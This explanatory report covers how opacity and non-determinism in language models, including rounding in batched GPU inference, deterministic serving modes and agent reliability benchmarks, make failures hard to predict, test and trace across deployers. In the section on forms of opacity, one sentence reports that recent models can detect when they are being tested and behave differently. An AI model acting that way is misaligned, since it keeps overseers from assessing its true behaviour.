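# How opacity and non-determinism in generative AI contribute to systemic failure

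## What opacity, non-determinism and systemic failure mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Its most widely used form is the large language model, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, called providers, run the leading models and sell access to them. Organisations called deployers buy this access and build the models into their own products or work, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a hospital's tool for summarising notes. The deployer's software sends each request to an endpoint, a network address that the provider controls, and receives an answer.

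Opacity and non-determinism make the failures of these models hard to deal with. Opacity is the lack of a usable account of why a system produced an output. Non-determinism means that the same input to the same deployed system can give different outputs. An engineer debugging ordinary software can usually reproduce an error by repeating the input that triggered it, then read the code to find the faulty line. With a language model, repeating the input may not reproduce the error, and there may be no faulty line to find. Where many organisations rely on the same few providers, one such fault can go unnoticed in all of their products at once.

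### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the result, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes it, is a list as long as the vocabulary whose entries lie between zero and one and add up to one. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

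$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Lowering it widens the gaps between the tokens' scores, and raising it narrows them. At $T=1$, a one-point lead makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as its rival; at $T=0.5$, the same lead makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

Take a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, and the unfinished sentence "The application was".

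| Candidate token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| refused | 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| withdrawn | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At $T=1$ the exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the third column. At $T=0.5$ the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the same calculation is applied to them. The software then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Two identical requests would produce the same token about 51 per cent of the time at $T=1$ and about 77 per cent of the time at $T=0.5$.

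The difference affects the rest of the text, because every later score depends on the text so far. A run that drew "refused" will probably give reasons for a refusal, and those reasons may read as well as reasons for an approval would have.

The formula is undefined at temperature zero because it would require dividing by zero. By convention, temperature zero means always choosing the token with the highest score, so the example would yield "approved" every time.

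### Forms of opacity

None of this explains why "approved" scored 2.0. The model calculated that score using its weights, which are billions of numerical values adjusted during training, not rules about applications written by a programmer.

Most later writers start from the classification of opacity that Jenna Burrell published in 2016. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* lists her three forms as intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. Burrell traced the third to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and the kind of reasoning people can follow.

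The forms of opacity call for different remedies, which John Danaher discusses in *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Secrecy is a human decision, so a change in the law can undo it, or an outside auditor can inspect the system on the public's behalf. Education can reduce technical illiteracy, and journalists can explain the systems in plain terms. For the third form, Danaher sees no remedy except redesigning the system so that it does not depend on opaque mechanisms.

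*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) shows how widely cases of opacity differ. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a fairly simple statistical model. It is protected as a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the company gave them access. Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs would not restore oversight of the most advanced AI models, partly because recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis drawn from six cases that he rated alone, but his ratings do not affect the contrast between a model that is hard to assess because it is secret and one that would remain hard to assess even with full access.

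Unreadable weights make a failure hard to investigate, and so does secrecy about the serving stack (the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that turn weights into answers) and the provider's updates to it. This is a modern form of Burrell's corporate secrecy, and it can hinder an investigation even when the weights did not cause the fault. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of disclosure. The average was just under 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed both the items and the set of companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, though seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse.

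Some of the items cover information a deployer would need to notice an update: a change log, a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, and the quantization of the model that customers receive, meaning how coarsely the provider has rounded the weights to save memory and computing. Alibaba disclosed enough to earn the point for versioning, but DeepSeek did not.

A third obstacle, which Burrell's list does not quite capture, is missing logs on the deployer's side. A deployer that stored only the final answers cannot determine a month later which model version produced a wrong one, at what temperature, or with which documents in the prompt. The nearest idea in the philosophical literature is what Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, calls run transparency, which is knowledge of a program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.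 Creel separates it from knowledge of the algorithm and knowledge of the code, and argues that a person can have any of the three without the others. In her example, cosmic rays corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's stored data by flipping single bits, which reading the program would not reveal.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, includes an article on automatically generated logs among its duties for high-risk systems. Deployers of other systems can largely choose which logs to keep.

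Writers disagree about whether opacity is a property of the system itself. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats it as a lasting structural property of large models, which secrecy and poor documentation only add to. Facchini and Termine argue instead that a system is opaque to a particular person, for a particular purpose, when that person has limited access to what matters for explaining, predicting and controlling its behaviour. Their view is more useful for studying failures because the people involved have access to different information. A provider's engineers may be able to look up which server handled a request, while the deployer sees an answer and perhaps an error code. Neither can tell why the model gave that answer by inspecting its weights.

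### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. Besides temperature, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes two common ways of shaping the random draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a chosen threshold. In the example above at $T=1$, a threshold of 0.9 would keep "approved" and "refused", which together reach 0.910, and exclude "withdrawn". Randomness can also improve results. One technique samples several worked solutions to the same mathematics problem and combines their answers, with large gains on benchmarks, but it helps only if the solutions can differ.

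Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. The remaining differences come from small numerical effects in the software and hardware that run the model, and they matter most when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how these effects change token probabilities and found that models were less sensitive when more of their probabilities were close to zero or one. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation.

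A provider can replace the weights behind an endpoint, edit the hidden instructions that accompany every request or send some of the traffic to other hardware. Strictly speaking, the deployer is then using a different system, so the resulting change in answers is not non-determinism. But without a notice or a version number, the deployer cannot distinguish that change from the ordinary variation in answers.

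Agents add another source of non-determinism. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent asked to repair a program might reasonably begin by opening either the error log or the source code. Whatever it finds becomes part of the input to its next step. Even if two runs of the same task differ only in that first random choice, ten steps later they are working from different material and may be pursuing different theories of the bug.

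### Determinism is not predictability

A perfectly repeatable, or deterministic, model would help with only one part of the problem. It would always give the same output for the same input, but that wouldn't help anyone predict its output for an input nobody has tried.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models a fixed table of data on gene activity and asked, in two similar wordings, for a ranked list of 20 genes from a group of borderline candidates. Each wording could produce highly stable lists over repeated runs, but the two wordings could lead to different genes. For some models the two wordings gave almost identical lists, and for others the lists hardly overlapped. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in what they asked for. A scientist who repeatedly tested only one wording could have seen consistent lists and had no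 warning that the other would give different genes.

Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier work in which small changes to the structure of a prompt, such as its phrasing or the labels of the answer options, shifted performance by up to 30 per cent. One changed word may be enough, and in most products customers choose the words, not the deployer.

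Random outcomes can also be predictable in aggregate. A casino cannot predict the next roll of a die, but it can predict the overall results of a year of rolls very well. Similarly, a model that fails at random on 2 per cent of requests, at a measured rate, may be easier to plan around than one that always fails on certain phrasings that nobody has discovered. Setting the temperature to zero can even make testing harder. *GYROval* repeats Miller's statistical warning that lowering the temperature may bias an estimate of a model's performance or merely move the variance to where repeated runs cannot reduce it. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60 of 100 sampled runs, it will answer correctly practically every time at temperature zero, and the weakness will not show up in the test results.

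### Predicting, testing and locating

Anyone responsible for such a system faces three tasks. Predicting a failure means working out in advance which inputs it will occur on, or at least how often it will occur. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs to see whether the failure occurs. Locating the cause means tracing a past failure to its source, which may be the weights, the prompt, a document the system looked up, the serving stack or the deployer's code.

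Opacity most hinders the first and last of these tasks. Without readable rules, nobody can derive the bad inputs. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that the resulting unpredictability is an operational problem as well as an ethical one, and that using such a system may be negligent if the user could foresee dangerous results. Non-determinism has more effect on testing. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, a single test will miss it 98% of the time.

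Non-determinism also makes it harder to find errors by comparing the outputs of independent systems. Creel recounts how cosmologists ran the same calculation through two independent software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. The comparison worked because both packages should have produced the same number. Two sound answers from language models can differ in every sentence, so disagreement between them is a much weaker sign that something is wrong.

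Opacity and non-determinism can accompany a fault without causing it. Suppose an ordinary bug in a provider's routing software spoils one answer in a hundred. Users expect an occasional odd answer and will simply ask again, so non-determinism hides the bug even though it did not cause it. An outage caused by a data centre losing power can be explained without either property.

### Systemic failure

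A systemic failure affects many organisations that appear independent. It can spread from one to another when one organisation's wrong output becomes another's input, or it can hit many at once because they share a dependence, often one they do not know about. For example, a bank might buy assistants from two vendors so that it can switch to the second if the first breaks down (failover). If both vendors send their requests to the same provider, an outage there could disable both assistants. Even separate providers may not be enough if their models tend to get the same questions wrong.

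European law defines "systemic risk" differently. Under the definition that accompanies *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. The reasoning, given in *Recital 111*, is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

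A small, cheap model that sorts invoices for thousands of firms could cause a systemic failure, and so could a faulty router in front of a model of any size. Systemic failure and systemic risk, as the EU AI Act uses the term, both involve reach. But the Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas a failure is an event.

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, sets out the best-known theory of accidents that no single component explains. Perrow called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time, and tightly coupled if each step follows so closely on the last that there is little chance to intervene. In a system with both features, small faults combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable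 however hard the staff try, and extra safety devices can add to the complexity. Researchers at Berkeley later studied organisations, including air traffic control, that had avoided catastrophe under these conditions, which suggests that "inevitable" is too strong. Opacity adds to complexity in Perrow's sense because it conceals interactions, and a shared endpoint tightens the coupling because a change there can reach every deployer at once. However, his theory is about several faults that interact. If a provider goes offline and a thousand products fail through one well-understood dependency, that is a single fault with widespread effects, and a deployer can prepare for it with a fully independent backup.

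## Why one prompt sent 1,000 times gave 80 different answers

At temperature zero, a model always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should produce identical text. Horace He tested this in September 2025 for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large Alibaba model that anyone can download and run, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time.

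The model's 1,000 completions contained 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 and ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split many more times at later tokens.

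Both continuations are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment measured whether the model gave the same answer each time, not whether its biographies were accurate.

### From a rounding error to a different sentence

The variation starts with the way computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits. Writing out $10^{20} + 0.1$ exactly takes 22, so the computer drops the 0.1. Whether the 0.1 survives a longer sum then depends on the order of addition:

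$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In another demonstration, the lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

A language model calculates its scores by adding up long lists of products. The programs that do this on a graphics chip (GPU) are called kernels, and the fastest order for a kernel to add in depends on how busy the chip is. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so batches are larger when traffic is heavier. In a large batch, there is enough work for each of the chip's cores to compute whole sums. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and add the subtotals at the end.

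Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core working from left to right gets 1004 and rounds it to 1000. The same happens with each further 4, so its total is 1000. If two cores share the list, one adds 1000 and 4 and gets 1000, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Adding those results gives 1008, which rounds to 1010, a different total from the same numbers.

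In a real model, such discrepancies shift the scores slightly, which usually does not change the text. In the earlier example, "approved" scored a full point higher than "refused", and rounding would not normally close that gap. But if one token scores 20.01 and another 20.00, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order, and the texts then diverge from that token on.

The server's cache, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, can also change the order of addition. In an example from the post, a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. It needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones if it handles them separately, but only four blocks if it handles all 128 together, which changes the order of addition.

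### What the older explanation leaves out

Engineers have often blamed the varying answers on the many threads that a GPU runs at once. They reason that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and that the total depends on that order. Willison (2025), a developer who wrote about the post, had believed this himself.

An atomic add lets each GPU core add its result to a shared total as soon as the result is ready, so the order of the additions can vary between runs. But Thinking Machines Lab says a model normally calculates its scores without atomic adds. A batch usually gives the cores enough separate work that they don't need to split a sum, and a kernel that does split one can combine the parts in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical. When it then multiplied one row of a matrix alone, and again as the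 first of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The matrices' entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls the thread explanation incomplete because the rounding, though real, does not by itself explain why the order of addition changes between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that some libraries use atomic operations for speed, so threads may still matter on some set-ups.

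In the lab's account, the server as a whole is deterministic, meaning that it returns the same answers when given exactly the same requests in the same batches. But a customer of a busy shared endpoint controls only one of those requests and cannot see the others, so other people's traffic acts as a hidden input. Opacity and dependence on a shared provider therefore both contribute to the variation. A customer with a private server could remove this source of variation by sending one request at a time. Different chips would not help, because the lab expects the same effect on servers that run models on ordinary processors or on Google's TPUs.

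### Keeping the order of addition fixed

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, it used a single kernel configuration for every batch size, which was about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's standard library. For attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, it fixed the size of the parts into which the kernel splits a sum. For example, a list of 1,000 items always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

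With these kernels, the Feynman prompt produced 1,000 identical completions. This is much better evidence for the batch explanation than the 80 different completions alone, because the variation disappeared when the lab removed the suspected cause.

Deterministic serving was substantially slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary serving software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short completions. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The lab said it had put no significant effort into making the kernels fast.

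By 2026, vLLM and SGLang, the two best-known open-source programs for running models on one's own servers, both offered a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode within weeks of the post. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34 per cent.

Later measurements of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely with the model, the hardware and the traffic. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary modes. Some of the largest gaps came from overloaded runs in which the queue kept growing. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one customer's request requires determinism, the whole batch has to go through the slower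 kernels, which cut throughput by 56 per cent in its test.

Both papers propose faster alternatives, so their researchers had a reason to look for cases in which the existing modes are slow. Still, the alternatives suggest that much of the slowdown is avoidable. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels but stopped the software from choosing between them according to the batch, which brought the time per token down to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch and reports an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent, whereas vLLM's own mode more than doubled the time. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the shape repeatable, by padding.

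A server may vary things that batch invariance does not cover. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, changed the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server processed a long prompt, and its use of the cache. They also compared scores calculated one token at a time with scores for the same text processed in one pass. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations gave identical scores in every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some differing scores in every kind of test. A deterministic mode that gives identical scores with one model may therefore not do so with another. These results do not show that the modes fail in ordinary use, because a difference in the last bits of a score need not change any words in the answer.

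### Whether large providers offer it

No large provider appears to offer answers that repeat exactly, bit for bit, from its ordinary endpoints. The best test is in Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026). In October 2026, Suzuki sent repeated requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, such as Anthropic's own and Amazon's. None of the 14 combinations of model and service returned the same output every time for every prompt.

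Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest Claude model in the test, ran at temperature zero. The current OpenAI models and the two newer Claude models rejected the setting, and Google's documentation says that its newer models ignore it. Variation in the other models' answers could therefore come from the random draw, rounding or something else inside the provider's service, and a customer cannot separate these causes.

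*LLM-42* suggests that the slower kernels may be why deterministic serving remains largely confined to debugging and verification. Developers have a stronger reason to accept slower kernels in training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates practice answers and another uses them to update the weights, and the two may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch could make a training run collapse partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last bit, and also when the lab corrected for the mismatch mathematically. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains its V4 model.

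### How much answers vary at temperature zero

*Beyond Reproducibility* recorded token probabilities over 50 repeated runs to see how rounding affects the generated text. The study used models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters and placed each test prompt in batches with other prompts. About 90 per cent of the probabilities examined varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1 per cent varied by 5 points or more.

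The large movements occurred mostly where a token had a probability of about 0.2 to 0.8. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is its lead in score over the second. A small change in the lead, $\Delta d$, changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta d$. If the lead shifts by 0.04, a token at 0.5 moves by 0.01, while a token at 0.99 moves by only 0.0004.

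The range of 0.2 to 0.8 matters mainly for sampled text. At temperature zero, the shift affects the output only if it changes which token is most probable. In the two-token case, a shift of 0.04 can do this only if the leading token has a probability below about 0.51, so a token at 0.7 would be chosen every time.

Longer answers contain more near-ties, so they are more likely to diverge. If, for illustration, each token had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping, an answer of 2,048 tokens would have about an 18 per cent chance of diverging somewhere, and one of 32,768 tokens about 96 per cent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) used those two lengths as the token limits for ordinary models and reasoning models respectively when it compared their accuracy under 12 hardware and software configurations and three levels of numerical precision.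 Greater precision reduces the fluctuations, according to earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Reproducibility*, but storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the memory a model needs.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. The ratio was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, accessed through its endpoint, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, run on a local machine. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 0.05 over 20 runs or about 0.03 over 30, because its one answer is still counted.

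The measure also depends heavily on the number of runs. The Feynman experiment would score 0.08, lower than either model, although two of its completions picked at random would rarely match. Nicholson ran the Llama model one request at a time with fixed seeds. Under the batch explanation, that should produce no variation, so either something else varied or the description of the set-up is incomplete. The paper also calls the model Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another. The paper shows that two set-ups differed, but it cannot show whether the model, the hardware or the serving software was responsible.

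Most of the models in these studies are old. Both of Nicholson's models date from 2024, and the Qwen model in the Feynman experiment dates from July 2025. Their age matters little to why the answers vary, because the variation comes from the arithmetic and the serving software, but current models may well vary at different rates.

### When different wording becomes a different decision

Many changes of wording are harmless. To find out how many are harmful, Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school math problems at three levels of load, and Suzuki asked models whether public documents on blood glucose meters met specific requirements. All results below come from runs at temperature zero.

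| Task and model | Cases | Text changed | Answer or label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,319 | 790 | 33 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B | 1,319 | 484 | 16 |
| Device documents, Gemma 4 31B on a private server | 70 | 58 | 5 |
| Device documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic | 70 | 31 | 4 |
| Device documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon | 70 | 2 | 0 |

The Qwen model's final answer changed on one in every 24 mathematics problems where its text changed. Gemma's label changed on about one in every 12 device documents where its text changed. The two studies used different numbers of runs, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The gap is plausible, though, because a model can reach the one right answer to a school mathematics problem by many routes, while deciding whether a document satisfies a requirement is often a matter of judgement.

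The Gemma result is the clearest evidence that rounding can change a decision. Suzuki ran the model on his own server with eight programs sending requests at once. Five labels changed when batch invariance was off. When he switched it on, all 350 outputs were identical, but the run took 18 per cent longer. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic assessment system and carried out the study alone, so an independent repetition would be useful. His finding agrees with the mathematics results, which a different group obtained using different models.

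In one case from the commercial tests, a change in the generated text led to a different decision. The requirement was for a study to include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted studies that had used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it quoted different studies from the same document, with two measurements each, and answered "Not satisfied". The other three runs that day answered "Cannot determine". The model was sampling at its default setting, so rounding may not have caused the difference. But a difference caused by rounding would affect the decision in the same way, because runs that quote different passages base their answers on different evidence.

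A decision is therefore most at risk when two answers are about equally likely, or when an early choice determines what evidence the model considers next. The second problem arises at every step an agent takes. The evidence a model cites can also change while its label stays the same. Over five runs in one day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts but cited different passages on 23.

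Reducing a model's reasoning usually made its labels less consistent. Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight combinations of model and route that allowed it. The number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, through OpenAI's own service, it rose from 14 to 42. Shorter outputs should contain fewer near-ties, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that works through the evidence reaches the same label from several starting points, while one that answers at once depends on a single uncertain choice.

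Overall accuracy can hide this variation. The Qwen model's score on the mathematics problems stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent at the three loads, even though 33 answers changed, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. They tested hosted models, so an outsider cannot rule out other changes behind the endpoint.

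A stable average may do little to reassure a company that deploys a model. In many countries, a company that gives customers different answers to identical questions may face claims of deception or discrimination, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025).

Changes in answers caused by rounding are unlikely to amount to a systemic failure on their own. They depend on the prompt and the batch it is processed in, so they should be scattered across customers and over time. The greater danger is that this routine variation hides a real fault, such as the compiler bug that affected some of Anthropic's answers in 2025.

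### What repeatable output leaves unsolved

A deterministic server gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, even if the answer is wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues took measurements that give an idea of how common repeatable errors are. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3 and above, so the random draw was still active, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge test. It was consistent but wrong on 18 per cent of the questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes than this one, which dates from 2024, but they can still be consistently wrong.

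Determinism can make an error more widespread. If a near-tie makes a model give a bad answer to eight of every 1,000 customers who send exactly the same prompt, a deterministic version will give that answer to all 1,000 or to none. In practice, deployers wrap their customers' questions in different instructions, which limits the effect. It would be greatest where many organisations used the same vendor's unmodified template.

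Disagreement between runs is also useful, because researchers use it as a sign that a model is uncertain. Repeating a prompt on a deterministic server no longer produces that disagreement. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues more broadly against deterministic inference. Suzuki replies that the operator of a deterministic system can still vary its configuration on purpose and see which answers change. This works for an organisation that runs its own model, but a customer of a commercial endpoint cannot change the chip or the kernel settings.

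A repeatable model can still give different answers when a prompt is reworded. When Nicholson replaced words in the prompts with synonyms at temperature zero, the proportion of different answers rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for the Llama model. Some answers differed only in wording, but fixed kernels would not have prevented those differences.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for a fixed configuration. Suzuki moved his whole pipeline from one model of Nvidia GPU to another without changing the software or its settings. Of 776 assessments, 34 received a different label. This was partly because earlier stages had retrieved different passages, but 30 labels changed even among the 650 assessments with identical prompts. A second machine with the new GPU reproduced the first one's results exactly. A provider that moves customers between types of chip could change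 some of their decisions even if every chip worked perfectly.

Repeatability makes failures easier to investigate while the configuration stays fixed. An engineer can rerun the failed request, changing one thing at a time to see which change removes the error. Suzuki stored a digital fingerprint of the output at every stage and, after the move to the new GPU, used the fingerprints to find the first stage at which each assessment had diverged. If that stage is the model, the engineer can reproduce the wrong answer but still has no readable explanation of why the weights produced it.

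## What repeated runs of the same agent task reveal about testing

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the percentage solved. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) ran customer-service tasks several times each. The best agent tested, which used OpenAI's gpt-4o, solved about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25 per cent.

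The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks. The agent can look up and change records in a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and must follow a written policy. Another language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent cannot see. Each task has only one correct final state of the database, so a program can grade the run by comparing the database with that state. The program also checks that the agent's replies contain any figures the customer asked for, such as a refund amount.

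The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording differed from run to run while the request stayed the same.

### How pass^k works

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{average over tasks of}\quad \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

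The denominator is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k successful runs. For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the task contributes 0.62 to pass^2. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, and this method overestimates on average.

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming puzzles, where automatic tests can pick out a correct answer from several attempts, but an agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets only one attempt.

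The two agents below have the same average success rate. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task. The steady agent always solves the same 80 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The 17 per cent is $0.8^8$. Running each task once reveals all of the steady agent's failures, and a deployer could send those kinds of request to its staff. The erratic agent can fail on any task, so the deployer has no particular group of requests to redirect. Retrying would usually work, but something would first have to detect the failure.

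Real agents fall between these extremes. If gpt-4o's chance of success had been 61 per cent on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent. The actual figure was much higher, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model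 allowed it.

Their overall reliability score combines consistency across runs, robustness to changes in wording and tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over the 24 months, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but were only slightly more consistent. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

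Part of the slow progress may come from how the study measures consistency. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, its score for consistent outcomes is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent, although its pass^k rises slightly. GAIA's flat trend could partly reflect models that now occasionally solve hard tasks they used to always fail.

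Reliability has therefore improved since 2024, but more slowly than accuracy, at least on these two benchmarks. The researchers used only one agent program for each benchmark, and a different one might give different results. They acknowledge that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

### How far a score moves between runs

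An agent's score also changes when the entire benchmark is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests to fix or change software. They combined each model with two agent programs and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 2-point improvement reported after one run may therefore be due to chance alone.

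One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on average with an agent program called R2E-Gym. Its chance of solving a task at least once in five runs was 52.9 per cent, and its chance of solving it all five times was 15.5 per cent. The gap was smaller for the stronger Devstral-2 with the other program, whose chances were 76.2 and 49.1 per cent.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. It also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average with the other program from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, so a deployer that chose it for repeatability could have lost about a third of the successes and still had varying results.

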